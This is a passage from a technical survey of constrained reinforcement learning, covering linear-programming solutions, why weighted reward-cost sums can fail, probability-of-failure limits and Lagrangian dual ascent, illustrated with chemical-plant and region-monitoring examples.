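Here r and c are the expected reward and cost of a step, start(x) is the probability of starting in x, and P(x | x′, u′) is the probability of moving from x′ to x under action u′. Under the equation for x, the agent acts in x exactly as often as an episode starts there or a transition leads there. For undiscounted risk, γ is 1 and episodes must end under every policy.

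The agent turns a solution into a policy by dividing each action's d by the total d for that state. If d is 3 for "hold" and 1 for "raise" in some state, the agent holds with probability 3/4. For the three-action example, the program has one state and three unknowns that add up to 1. It maximises 0.4 · d(middle) + d(risky), subject to 0.1 · d(middle) + 0.2 · d(risky) being at most 0.1. The solution is 0.5 for safe, 0 for middle and 0.5 for risky.

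Counting equations gives a second proof that one randomised state is enough. If a linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible set, where the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of constraints, not counting d ≥ 0. With n states and one cost limit, at most n + 1 unknowns are positive. If the agent visits all n states, each needs at least one positive unknown, so at most one state can have two and be randomised. Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, proves the corresponding result for long-run averages, with at most one randomised state per constraint. The standard textbook, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, covers the linear program, the Lagrangian approach and the number of randomisations.

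The method has two limits that explain why anyone would search over weights instead. It needs the transition probabilities, which a model-free agent does not have. It also needs a separate unknown for every state-action pair. Five sensors with 20 levels each give 3.2 million states, and with 10 actions there are 32 million unknowns. Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024) note in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that off-the-shelf solvers can handle such problems in principle but typically scale poorly. Geibel and Wysotzki compare their algorithm with earlier dynamic and linear programming methods and point out that those methods require a known model and do not extend easily to continuous states.

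### The scalarization fallacy

Even with the right weight, an agent that adds reward and weighted cost into one signal and solves the resulting ordinary MDP may not find an optimal policy for the constrained MDP. That policy may have to be randomised, but every ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, and a standard algorithm will usually return a deterministic one. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) and *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) both give this reason, and call the belief that the right weight is enough the "scalarization fallacy".

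At the right weight, the right policy is optimal for the weighted sum, but other policies can be equally optimal. In the three-action example with ξ = 0.2, the even mix of safe and risky achieves the optimal score of 0, but so do the safe action, the risky action and every other mix of the two. Some of these policies give up value unnecessarily and others break the threshold, and the weighted signal does not distinguish them.

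Ding and colleagues give an example in which the only optimal policy is randomised. It has two states, Left and Right, and in its simplest version only the first step counts. In Left, the agent can stay, for a reward and cost of 0, or move to Right, for a reward and cost of 1. In Right, every action has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, which offsets costs incurred in Left. The expected cost must be at most 0. If the process starts in Left with probability 3/4, the optimal policy is to stay there with probability 2/3, which gives a value of 1/2. Always staying is feasible but has a value of only 1/4, while always moving breaks the limit. Under a fixed λ, moving from Left scores 1 − λ and staying scores 0, so the agent always moves if λ is below 1 and always stays if λ is above 1. When λ is exactly 1, both actions score the same, so every mix of them is optimal for the weighted problem, including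 those that break the limit or have a lower value.

The required probability also depends on how often the process starts in each state. If it starts in Left two times out of three instead, with the same rewards, costs and transitions, the optimal agent stays with probability 1/2. In an ordinary MDP, the best action in a state does not depend on how likely the process was to start there.

Moskovitz and colleagues make an exception for thresholds near the lowest or highest value of the constrained quantity, where one signal dominates and the solution closely matches the optimal policy of an ordinary MDP. They illustrate this with a simulated walker under an upper limit on its height, for which a single signal is enough at the lowest and highest limits they show. In the three-action example, the match is exact at ω = 0, where the safe action is optimal, and at ω = 0.2 or above, where the risky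 one is. Near an extreme, the match is only approximate. At ω = 0.19, the optimal policy takes the risky action 95% of the time, for a value of 0.95. Always taking the risky action is close to this policy but exceeds the limit by 0.01, so a search that accepts only feasible policies still returns the safe action, with a value of 0.

### Why use deterministic policies, and what they cost

Given these losses, restricting the search to deterministic policies needs justification. Geibel and Wysotzki cite efficiency and predictable behaviour. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, argues against unpredictable behaviour with the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and adds that deterministic policies are easier to implement and help several agents coordinate.

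A mix of policies can meet the limit on average and still exceed it in individual episodes. Under the even mix of safe and risky, the risk is 0.1 before the draw. After the draw, it is 0 in half of the episodes and 0.2 in the other half, and the operator of a plant would know which kind of batch was running. Someone standing next to the plant during a risky batch could reasonably say that the limit of 0.1 had been broken. Ross shows that under one constraint on a long-run average, an optimal policy can follow a round-robin schedule without any randomness. Such a schedule makes the behaviour predictable but does not answer the objection, because half of the batches would still run at twice the permitted risk.

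The best deterministic policy, here the middle action, avoids the problem. Feinberg (2000) proves in *Constrained discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* that finding such a policy is NP-hard in general. No known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof shows that the task includes the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once.

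An algorithm that always found the best deterministic policy within a cost limit would also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once. The construction treats the network's n nodes as states and the links out of each node as actions. A deterministic policy selects one link at each node, so an agent that leaves the start either returns every k steps or never returns. The discounted number of visits to the start is 1/(1 − γᵏ) if the agent returns and 1 if it does not. This total serves as both the value to maximise and the cost, with a limit of 1/(1 − γⁿ). With four nodes and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 2.91. Loops of two or three nodes exceed it, with totals of about 5.26 and 3.69, so the best feasible total is 2.91 if the network has a round trip through all four nodes and 1 if it does not. Trying every policy soon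 becomes impractical, since 20 states with 4 actions each already allow about a trillion deterministic policies.

The problem is hard to solve exactly in the worst case, but it can be approximated. For a single constraint of any of several common types, including a limit on expected cost, McMahan gives an algorithm that stays within the limit and comes as close as desired to the best deterministic value. Its running time is polynomial in the problem size and the inverse of the permitted error. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) covers a broader class of constraints by allowing the cost to exceed the limit by a small amount ε. The resulting policy has at least the value of the best deterministic policy within the original limit.

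The 2025 algorithm adds a remaining budget to each state. When the agent acts, it also chooses a budget for each possible next state. With a budget of 0.10 and two equally likely next states, it could assign 0.05 to one and 0.15 to the other, because the average is still 0.10. This turns a limit on the whole episode into a condition on each step. Rounding the budgets keeps the number of distinct values manageable.

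In the three-action example with ε = 0.01, the guarantee is a value of at least 0.4 and a risk of at most 0.11. A user who cannot accept a risk of 0.11 could lower the limit to 0.09, but the best deterministic choice would then be the safe action, and the guaranteed value would drop to 0. Neither algorithm replaces the weight search in a model-free setting, because both compute policies from known transition probabilities. Their policies may also take different actions on different visits to the same state, depending on the budget or the value still to be earned, which Geibel and Wysotzki's policies cannot do.

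### One weight for many starting states

So far every episode has begun in the same state. If episodes can begin in several states, each starting state has its own polygon and frontier, but a single ξ sets the same slope for all of them. The search described earlier then stops for all of them as soon as one starting state exceeds ω.

Suppose that the risk limit ω is 0.1 and that batches in the plant start warm or cold. From a warm start, gentle heating yields 60 tonnes with a risk of 0.04, and strong heating yields 100 tonnes with a risk of 0.12. From a cold start, gentle heating yields 50 tonnes with a risk of 0.01, and strong heating yields 60 tonnes with a risk of 0.05. The agent switches to strong heating when ξ reaches the extra risk divided by the extra yield, which is 0.08/40 = 0.002 for warm starts and 0.04/10 = 0.004 for cold starts. At ξ = 0.002, strong heating exceeds the limit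 for warm starts, so the search stops. Cold batches stay at 50 tonnes, although strong heating would yield 10 tonnes more at half the permitted risk.

A shared weight would be appropriate if the limit applied to the average risk over all starts. It would then allow risk where each unit of risk adds the most yield. If warm and cold starts are equally common, strong heating from both has an average risk of 0.085, and the search would continue past ξ = 0.004. Separate limits for each start are separate constraints, and each may need its own weight.

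Separate weights work well as long as warm and cold batches never pass through the same state. If both reach the same temperature at the same hour, the best action there may differ between the two weights, and the controller can choose the right one for each batch only if it remembers how the batch began. Geibel and Wysotzki's policies have no such memory. They note that the constrained problem for such policies is generally well defined only with a single starting state, because there may be no policy that is best from every starting state.

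## Cases in which no weight gives a feasible policy

Under a single limit on expected cost, an exact weight search finds a feasible policy whenever one exists, because its first round minimises that cost. This argument fails with two costs, because the policy that minimises one may leave the other high.

Suppose the plant can run a batch in three ways with equal yields. The hot way overheats with probability 0.10 and never builds up too much pressure. The compressed way never overheats and builds up too much pressure with probability 0.10. The middle way has a probability of 0.06 for each failure, which is the most the user permits, so only the middle way is feasible. If the two risks have weights λ₁ and λ₂, the middle way has a weighted risk of 0.06(λ₁ + λ₂). The better of the other two has a weighted risk of 0.10 times the smaller weight, which is at most 0.05(λ₁ + λ₂). Unless both weights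 are zero, the agent never selects the middle way, and whichever policy it learns breaks one of the limits.

Tossing a coin before each batch to choose between the hot and compressed ways would also be feasible, and would give each failure a probability of 0.05. At equal weights this mixture is optimal, but so is each way on its own, and a standard algorithm will usually return one of the two ways rather than the mixture.

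### Three regions and two minimum shares

In some problems with several constraints, no deterministic policy is feasible at all. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂, from a base R₀. From R₀ it must move to R₁ or R₂. From either region it can stay or return to R₀. It has to spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and a third in R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. (A minimum share of time in a region is the same as an upper limit on time spent elsewhere, so this is a constrained MDP with two costs.)

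An optimal policy chooses between the two available actions with equal probability in every state, so it spends a third of its time in each state. A deterministic policy always leaves R₀ for the same region, so it neglects the other.

A weighted sum gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. The optimal behaviour depends on the multipliers as follows, and swapping R₁ and R₂ gives the remaining cases.

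| Multipliers | Optimal behaviour | Long-run shares of time |
|---|---|---|
| λ₂ < λ₁ < 1 | Alternate between R₀ and R₁ | R₀ 1/2, R₁ 1/2, R₂ 0 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ < 1 | Alternate between R₀ and either region | R₀ 1/2, the two regions 1/2 together |
| λ₂ < λ₁ = 1 | Anything that avoids R₂ | R₂ 0 |
| λ₁ > 1 and λ₁ > λ₂ | Stay in R₁ | R₁ 1 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ > 1 | Stay in R₁ or stay in R₂ | One region 1, the other 0 |
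| λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | Anything | Any achievable shares |

Unequal multipliers always make the agent neglect a region. With equal multipliers below 1, the agent spends a quarter of its time or less in at least one region. When both multipliers equal 1, every step earns the same weighted reward, so every policy is optimal and maximizing that reward does not single out a feasible one.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues leave out the case of equal multipliers above 1. In this case, an agent can start in R₀, toss a coin once to choose between the other two regions, and stay in the chosen one forever. Its expected share of time in each of the two regions is one half, so it meets both constraints, but only in expectation. In every run it neglects one of them and never returns to R₀.

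### Letting the multipliers change while the agent works

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the monitoring problem by making the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent learns the best response to every combination of state and multipliers. During use, the multipliers start at 0 and the agent runs its policy in short blocks of steps, called epochs. After each epoch it updates both multipliers:

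new λᵢ = λᵢ − η · (share of the epoch spent in Rᵢ − 1/3), or 0 if this is negative.

With a step size η of 0.5, an epoch spent entirely outside R₁ raises λ₁ by 0.17, and an epoch spent entirely in R₁ lowers it by 0.33. The multipliers rise until one passes 1. The agent then stays in the region with that multiplier until the multiplier has fallen, and by then the other region's multiplier has risen.

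Each multiplier thus tracks how far the agent's total time in a region has fallen short of the requirement. It rises by at least η times the accumulated shortfall, so the average shortfall must shrink as long as the multiplier stays bounded. For instance, if λ₁ is at most 2 after 1000 epochs, the average shortfall in R₁ is at most 2/(0.5 × 1000) = 0.004. In a simulation with 1000 epochs of ten steps each, the agent kept switching between policies that each break a constraint, but its average share of time in R₁ was one third.

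Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages satisfy every constraint with probability 1, and that the expected reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to η. They assume that rewards are bounded, that some policy satisfies every constraint by a positive margin, and that each epoch gives an unbiased estimate of its policy's long-run averages.

The method has three drawbacks. The agent has to learn how to respond to all multiplier values that may occur, which adds one input per constraint. It also has to keep measuring the constrained quantities and updating the multipliers during use, because no fixed setting gives a good policy. Finally, the guarantee covers only long-run averages, so the agent may neglect a region for a while and make up for it later. This is acceptable for monitoring, but not when a single violation can cause irreversible harm,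 such as an explosion in a chemical plant.

A second test required the agent to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a continuous space. After a million training iterations, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. The four minimums add up to only half of the agent's time. The task also had no other reward to maximise, so the test does not measure how much reward the method loses by meeting the requirements.

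One alternative is to save the policy from every epoch and draw one at random, which gives the same long-run averages. But this requires storing many neural networks, and averaging their parameters does not average their behaviour. Another alternative is to keep training a single policy while the multipliers change. In the three-state problem this also met the constraints on average, but at one point the agent took about 8000 epochs after λ₁ passed 1 to change its behaviour, because it first had to relearn the response. The violations in the meantime were larger.

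### Limits on the probability of a large total cost

A single constraint can defeat the weighted sum too, if it limits something other than an expected cost. Suppose action A always costs 5, while action B costs 0 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2. The user allows a total above 6 with probability at most 0.1. A never exceeds 6, whereas B does so with probability 0.2, so A is the only feasible action. (A mixture that uses B in at most half of the episodes is feasible as well.)

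The expected cost is 5 for A and 2 for B. If A earns no more reward than B, B scores higher at every positive λ, and A can at best tie with B at λ = 0. Raising λ increases B's lead.

If A earns 3 units more reward than B, any λ below 1 selects A. Geibel and Wysotzki's procedure would still miss A if the agent learned from expected cost but checked the violation probability. The first round, at ξ = 0, would select B, which has a violation probability of 0.2, and the search would stop and wrongly report that the task is infeasible. Their stopping rule assumes that risk is lowest at ξ = 0, which is true only if the learned cost and the tested risk are the same quantity.

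*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a policy whose expected cost is 1.8, within the limit of 1.95, but whose cost exceeds that limit in 81% of episodes.

The repair is to redefine the cost as 1 at the step when the running total first exceeds 6, and 0 at every other step. The expected cost is then the probability of a violation, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's definition of risk. This probability is 0 for A and 0.2 for B, so the weight search selects A in its first round, and the guarantee for a single constraint applies again.

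In longer episodes, the state must also contain the cost accumulated so far. A step that costs 4 is harmless after a total of 2 but causes a violation after a total of 5. An agent that cannot tell these situations apart cannot learn the risk of the step.

Geibel described this extension in 2006. Dividing the total into N intervals multiplies the number of states by N. If costs are discounted, the agent also needs the elapsed time to know how much the next cost counts, which multiplies the number of states again by the maximum episode length. With discounted costs, 20 intervals and episodes of up to 100 steps, a process with 50 states grows to 100,000 states. Rounding the totals into intervals also introduces errors, and the extended method did worst in Geibel's experiments.

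Yang and colleagues instead limit the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average cost in the worst fraction α of episodes. At α = 0.1 this average is 5 for A and 10 for B, so a limit of 6 correctly accepts A and rejects B. In general, this limit is stricter than necessary. An action whose cost is 20 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise meets the original limit, but its conditional value-at-risk is 10, so the limit of 6 rejects it.

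The algorithm estimates this quantity from the mean and variance of the cost, assuming that costs are normally distributed. For B the estimate is 9.0, which is close enough to the true value for the algorithm to reject B. For an action that has a cost of 7 with probability 0.11 and 0 otherwise, the estimate is about 4.6, while the true value is 7. The algorithm would accept this action even though it breaks the original limit.

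### Testing Geibel's claim

In 2006, Geibel wrote that his weighted method learns a policy that is "a feasible one for the CMDP (if the problem has a solution)", where CMDP stands for constrained MDP. He defines a CMDP as having one limit on an expected cost, averaged over the starting states, and the same discount factor for reward and cost. The guarantee for a single constraint applies to such problems, so the claim is correct if learning is perfect.

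The paper, which also covers limits on the probability of a large total, concludes that the parameters of all four of its methods can be adapted to produce a feasible policy for the original problem. Actions A and B are a counterexample to this claim for the weighted method, because no ξ selects A when B earns at least as much.

Geibel adds that the weighted method extends to more than two criteria. He does not say whether the feasibility claim also extends, but the example with three ways of running a batch shows that it cannot. That example has a single decision, so it fits his setting under any discount factor. The monitoring problem is weaker evidence because it constrains long-run averages, whereas Geibel constrains discounted totals.

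### Discounting yield but not risk

The claim also depends on using the same discount factor for value and cost. Discounting only the value makes the best action depend on how long ago the episode began. A small example shows how this can keep the learning algorithm from converging.

Each hour, the plant's controller either shuts down, which ends the batch safely, or runs for another hour. Running makes 15 tonnes, with a 10% chance of an explosion at the end of the hour. Let γ = 0.9 for yield, no discount for risk, and ξ = 0.01. A plan to run for a given number of hours and then shut down has these scores:

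| Hours | Discounted value | Risk | Score ξV − ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 45.0 | 0.34 | 0.106 |
| 12 | 72.7 | 0.72 | 0.009 |
| 13 | 73.8 | 0.75 | −0.007 |
| No limit | 78.9 | 1 | −0.211 |

The best plan is to run for four hours. But if the plant is still intact then, the best plan from that point is again to run for four hours. This conflict remains even if the state records the hour. The best policy for batches that start at hour 0 shuts down at hour 4, while the best policy for batches that start at hour 4 keeps running, so no stationary policy is best for both starting hours.

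Now suppose the state does not record the hour and the agent updates its tables exactly. If its greedy action is to shut down, the estimates for running cover one hour of production followed by a shutdown. The score is 0.050, which is above 0, so the greedy action changes to running. Each further update then adds an hour of production to the estimates, because the greedy action in the following hour is now to run. At 13 hours the score drops below 0 and the greedy action changes back to shutting down. The next update resets the estimates to one hour, and the cycle repeats.

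In practice, a shrinking learning rate can hide the problem. Geibel and Wysotzki expected oscillations in a grid world with unequal discount factors, but the algorithm settled on a feasible policy. They attributed this to the shrinking learning rate, which stops the estimates from changing but does not make the resulting policy optimal.

They also conjecture that the algorithm converges, possibly to a suboptimal policy, if the process can never return to an earlier state. Including a clock in the state prevents such returns. With batches of at most 12 hours, the agent in the example would settle on running for all 12, with a score of 0.009, instead of stopping after four. To find the four-hour plan, it would also have to multiply ξ by 0.9 after every hour. Running at hour t would then add 0.15 × 0.9ᵗ to the score and subtract 0.10, so running would be worthwhile only for the first four hours.

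Discounting risk at 0.9 as well restores convergence, but at this ξ the agent would learn to run without limit, which is certain to end in an explosion.

The first round of the weight search depends only on risk, so unequal discounting does not affect it and an exact search still finds a feasible policy. However, unequal discounting can lower the value of the final policy and remove the guarantee that later rounds converge.

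### A threshold inside the update

A different instability arises when the learning rule uses no weight and instead applies the threshold at every update. In each state, the rule discards actions whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold and picks the highest-value action from the rest. If none are left, it picks the action with the lowest risk. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) shows that this rule can switch between two policies forever.

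One example has four states in a row: a failure state, s₁, s₂ and a goal. The agent chooses only in s₁, where it can head left towards failure or right towards s₂. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction otherwise. From s₂ it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and falls back to s₁ with probability 0.7. Each step has a reward of −1, so heading left gives a higher return because it ends the episode sooner. The probability of failure may be at most 0.85.

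| Current policy in s₁ | Estimated risk of left | Estimated risk of right | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.82 | 0.59 | Left |
| Left | 0.89 | 0.73 | Right |

While the agent's policy is to head right, the estimated risk of left is the risk of heading left once and then right whenever the agent returns to s₁. This risk is 0.82, which is permitted, so the agent switches to left. Always heading left has a risk of 0.89, which is not permitted, so the agent switches back to right at the next update.

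Lee and colleagues discount the reward but not the risk, but the cycle also occurs without discounting. Heading left once and then right takes 2 undiscounted steps on average, compared with 3.3 for always heading right, so the agent makes the same switches. The weight search avoids this instability because it compares risk with the threshold only after learning at a fixed weight has settled. In the undiscounted version, the agent learns to head right with ξ below about 0.18. When ξ reaches that value, the agent learns to head left, and the search measures a risk of 0.89 and returns the policy of heading right.

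The remedy is to remember earlier tests and forbid any action that has failed one. Heading left fails at the second update, and from the third onwards the agent keeps heading right. However, a learning algorithm starts with arbitrary estimates, so a bad early estimate could permanently rule out a good action.

Lee and colleagues therefore apply the tests at increasingly long horizons. The probability of failing within one step does not depend on any later policy, so the agent can estimate it reliably. The agent then uses the resulting policy to estimate the probability of failing within two steps, and so on, and keeps an action only if it passes at every horizon. In the example, the estimated failure probabilities for heading left are 0.70, 0.70, 0.847, 0.847 and 0.878 at horizons of one to five steps, so the fifth test excludes that action. Since the set of permitted actions can only shrink,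 it must eventually stop changing.

In a larger grid world, the original rule kept switching for thresholds around 0.8 and classed unsafe policies as safe. The new method showed neither problem. However, it needs the transition probabilities, and it can forbid actions that are safe enough because its estimates tend to be too high. Lee and colleagues leave a model-free version to future work. They also warn that suitable settings can make the original rule's instability look like ordinary noise, especially when neural networks replace the tables.

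### What a single reward can express

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines whether a different single reward could succeed where weighted sums fail. It considers only Markovian rewards, which it defines as those that depend only on the current state and action, and it defines a task as a ranking of all policies from worst to best. Suppose a task ranks policies by their values under several reward signals with a common discount factor. The paper proves that if any single Markovian reward produces the same ranking, then some fixed weighted sum of the original signals does too. Therefore, if every weighted sum gets the ranking wrong, no other Markovian reward can reproduce it.

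Skalse and Abate rank the feasible policies of a constrained task by value and place all infeasible ones below them, ordered by how close they come to the limit. They prove that no single reward produces this ranking, except in degenerate cases: every policy meets the limit, no policy does better than just meeting it, or reward and cost rank all policies the same way.

A weighted sum can fail to reproduce the constrained ranking at any λ, because its score changes gradually with risk while the constrained ranking jumps at the threshold ω. In the plant with the cautious, moderate and hot policies and ω = 0.05, a mixture of cautious and hot yields 68 tonnes at a risk of exactly 0.050. A mixture of moderate and hot yields 81 tonnes at a risk of 0.051, which exceeds the threshold, so it must rank lower. A weighted sum ranks these mixtures correctly only if λ exceeds about 13,000, but then it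 also ranks the cautious policy above the moderate one. That is wrong because both policies are feasible and the moderate one yields more.

A user needs only one good policy, not a correct ranking of all policies. If the desired policy is deterministic, a suitable reward always exists, for example 0 for that policy's actions and −1 for all others. But the designer would have to know the policy already, and this reward may not be a weighted sum of the original signals. If the desired policy is randomised, no reward makes it the only optimum, so the monitoring problem has no perfect reward even under this weaker requirement.

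Skalse and Abate use the stronger definition because learning algorithms rarely find the exact optimum in complex environments. In the plant example at λ = 200, the moderate policy has the highest score, followed by the hot policy with 60 and the cautious policy with 58. An agent that fails to find the moderate policy will therefore prefer the hot policy, which causes an explosion in one batch out of five, to the cautious policy, which is feasible.

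The theorem applies to any fixed weight, including one that an adaptive method has found and then keeps. It does not apply to the adaptive procedure as a whole, which uses a different reward in each round and compares the results with a threshold that is not part of the reward. Skalse and Abate point to specialised algorithms that solve constrained tasks. The theorem also does not cover state augmentation, because the reward there depends on the current multipliers as well as the original state and action.

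## What theory proves about adjusting the weight by constraint violation

Lagrangian methods raise or lower the multiplier λ in proportion to the difference between the learned policy's risk and the threshold ω. With a single limit on an expected cost, this rule provably finds the right λ, and behaviour averaged over training is provably close to optimal. This result does not establish whether the final policy is also close to optimal, which is harder to prove.

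### The Lagrangian and the dual problem

The Lagrangian of a policy with value V and risk ρ is

L = V − λ(ρ − ω), with λ ≥ 0.

It differs from the weighted sum V − λρ only by λω, which is the same for every policy. The same policy is therefore best under both, but the extra term makes scores at different λ comparable. Call the highest L that any policy reaches at a given λ the dual function d(λ). A feasible policy has ρ ≤ ω, so its L is at least its V. It follows that d(λ) is never below the best feasible value, whatever λ is. Each λ thus gives an upper bound on what the user can hope for, and the dual problem is to find the λ with the lowest bound. (The bound V + (ω − ρ)/ξ for the weight search is the same number, with λ = 1/ξ.)

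In the three-action example, ω = 0.1. The safe action has value 0 and risk 0, the middle action has value 0.4 and risk 0.1, and the risky action has value 1 and risk 0.2.

| λ | L of safe | L of middle | L of risky | d(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |

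The lowest bound is 0.5, at λ = 5, and it equals the value of the even mix of safe and risky actions. This best multiplier, λ\*, is the rate at which the best achievable value rises with permitted risk at the threshold. If the user raised ω from 0.10 to 0.11, the mix could include the risky action 55% of the time and its value would rise by 0.05, or 5 per unit of risk. In the chemical plant with ω = 0.05, λ\* is 125, so one more percentage point of permitted risk is worth 1.25 tonnes.

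### Dual ascent

The slope of d at λ is ω − ρ, where ρ is the risk of the best policy at that λ. If this policy breaks the threshold, the slope is negative and a higher λ gives a lower bound. This leads to the update

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + η(ρ − ω),

where η is a step size. This is dual ascent. Several papers call it dual descent, because λ moves downhill on d.

In the three-action example with η = 1 and λ = 4.95, the risky action is best. Its risk exceeds the threshold by 0.1, so λ rises to 5.05. Now the safe action is best, and its risk is 0.1 below the threshold, so λ falls back to 4.95. These two steps repeat forever. Averaged over a cycle, the risk is 0.1 and the value is 0.5, the same as in the optimal mix, but neither policy in the cycle has that risk or value. Depending on when training stops, the user gets either the risky action, with a risk of 0.2, or the safe action,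 with a value of 0. A user who keeps the last feasible policy gets the safe action, as with the weight search.

Dual ascent usually starts at λ = 0, where risk is not penalized. From there, λ rises by 0.1 per update, and the agent takes the risky action for about 50 updates, at twice the permitted risk. With 100 episodes per update, that is about 1000 failures. The weight search starts with the minimum-risk policy and, in exact form, exceeds the risk threshold only in its last round. Dual ascent could also start high, and from λ = 10 it would take the safe action for the first 50 updates. But a designer who doesn't know λ\* cannot tell whether a given starting value is above it.

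A larger η shortens the unsafe phase but widens the later swings. In the plant, the hot policy's risk is 0.15 above the threshold and the moderate policy's is 0.01 below it. With η = 100, λ passes 125 after nine updates. The agent then settles into one hot round for every 15 moderate ones, which matches the optimal mixture and its average yield of 81.25 tonnes. With η = 10,000, a single hot round pushes λ so high that the agent falls back on the cautious policy. The cycle becomes one hot, three cautious and three moderate rounds. Average risk is still 0.05, but the average yield is only 74.3 tonnes.

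### Why the average is nearly optimal

Two inequalities explain this pattern for any process with one constraint. They hold when each round finds a policy that maximizes L at the current λ. Let λ start at 0, let V\* be the best feasible value (mixtures included), and let B be the largest possible distance between ρ and ω.

First, by the argument used for the monitoring problem, the average excess risk after T updates is at most λ/(ηT). In the three-action example, the average risk is 0.11 after 500 updates, because the average includes the first 50 updates, which were unsafe. It falls to 0.101 after 5000 updates.

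Second, the policy in each round has L ≥ V\*, so its value is at least V\* + λ(ρ − ω). The update also implies

(new λ)² ≤ λ² + 2ηλ(ρ − ω) + η²B².

Adding this up over all rounds shows that the average of λ(ρ − ω) is at least −ηB²/2, so the average value is at least V\* − ηB²/2. For the plant, this means the loss is at most 1.1 tonnes at η = 100. At η = 10,000 the bound is above 100 tonnes, which is too large to be useful.

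The step size η also has units. Measuring yield in kilograms instead of tonnes multiplies λ\* by 1000, so dual ascent with the same η needs 1000 times as many updates to reach it. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe their Lagrangian method as invariant to the scale of the reward. This holds for the target trade-off, but at a fixed step size the time needed to reach it still depends on the reward scale.

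### Zero duality gap

In the example, the lowest value of d equalled the best feasible value, so the duality gap was zero. Non-convex problems often have a nonzero gap, and this problem is non-convex because a policy's value is not a concave function of its action probabilities. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is still zero, for continuous states and actions and any number of constraints. The proof requires bounded rewards and a policy that meets every constraint with some margin.

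The proof treats the best value as a function of the thresholds. If two policies are optimal for two different settings of the thresholds, the average of their occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of a third policy, whose value and costs are the averages of theirs. This third policy meets the averaged thresholds, so the best value there is at least the average of the two best values. The function is therefore concave, which makes the duality gap zero. With finitely many states and one constraint, its graph is the frontier of the polygon of value-cost pairs that policies can achieve.

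The result requires a rich enough class of policies. If the agent can only choose a single action, the best feasible value in the three-action example is 0.4 but the lowest bound is 0.5, a gap of 0.1. For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues bound the loss by the network's approximation error ε times a factor that includes 1/(1 − γ) and the multipliers of a slightly tightened problem. With rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, a multiplier of 5, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 6, while returns can be as high as 100. They acknowledge that most networks in use cannot approximate every policy because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. For example, a bell-shaped distribution over heating levels cannot favor both very low and very high levels over those in between.

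A grid experiment illustrates the theory. An agent has to cross the grid by one of two bridges and must avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best response to each λ, the gap nearly vanished. With a single learning step per update, it shrank more slowly. Forcing the agent to act the same way throughout each block of cells widened the gap, and with very large blocks the agent failed to learn the task.

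The duality gap can also be non-zero if the user does not know the transition probabilities and asks for a guarantee under the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) computes a non-zero gap in an example where a probability lies between two bounds. The gap disappears when the bounds coincide. Worst-case values are not expectations under one fixed process, so the averaging step in the proof no longer works.

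The policy learned at λ\* can be infeasible even when the gap is zero. A zero gap means only that the lowest bound equals the best feasible value. At λ = 5, the safe action, the risky action and their mixes still tie (the scalarization fallacy again). Calvo-Fullana and colleagues reach the same diagnosis for their monitoring problem, where no multiplier gives a good policy. They rule out non-convexity as the explanation because the gap is zero.

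This also limits the convergence theorem that Paternain and colleagues prove for dual ascent, because the theorem bounds d(λ) but not the policy's risk. In the example, d is 0.505 at both λ = 4.95 and λ = 5.05, within 1% of the optimum, but the policy's risk is 0.2 at λ = 4.95 and 0 at λ = 5.05.

### Learning the policy and the multiplier at different speeds

Each update of λ described so far comes after a policy has been fully learned. Running reinforcement learning to convergence hundreds of times takes a lot of computation, so most practical methods update both at once and change λ more slowly. This idea entered reinforcement learning with *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005), published in the same year as Geibel and Wysotzki's journal paper. It analyses a method with separate learning speeds. (In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the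 policy and the critic estimates its value.) The analysis uses the envelope theorem from economics, which justifies the slope of d above: at a maximum, one can ignore how the policy responds to a small change in λ.

Tessler and colleagues use three speeds. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest. From the critic's point of view the policy hardly moves, and from the policy's point of view λ hardly moves. Their first theorem covers the policy and the multiplier, and requires that

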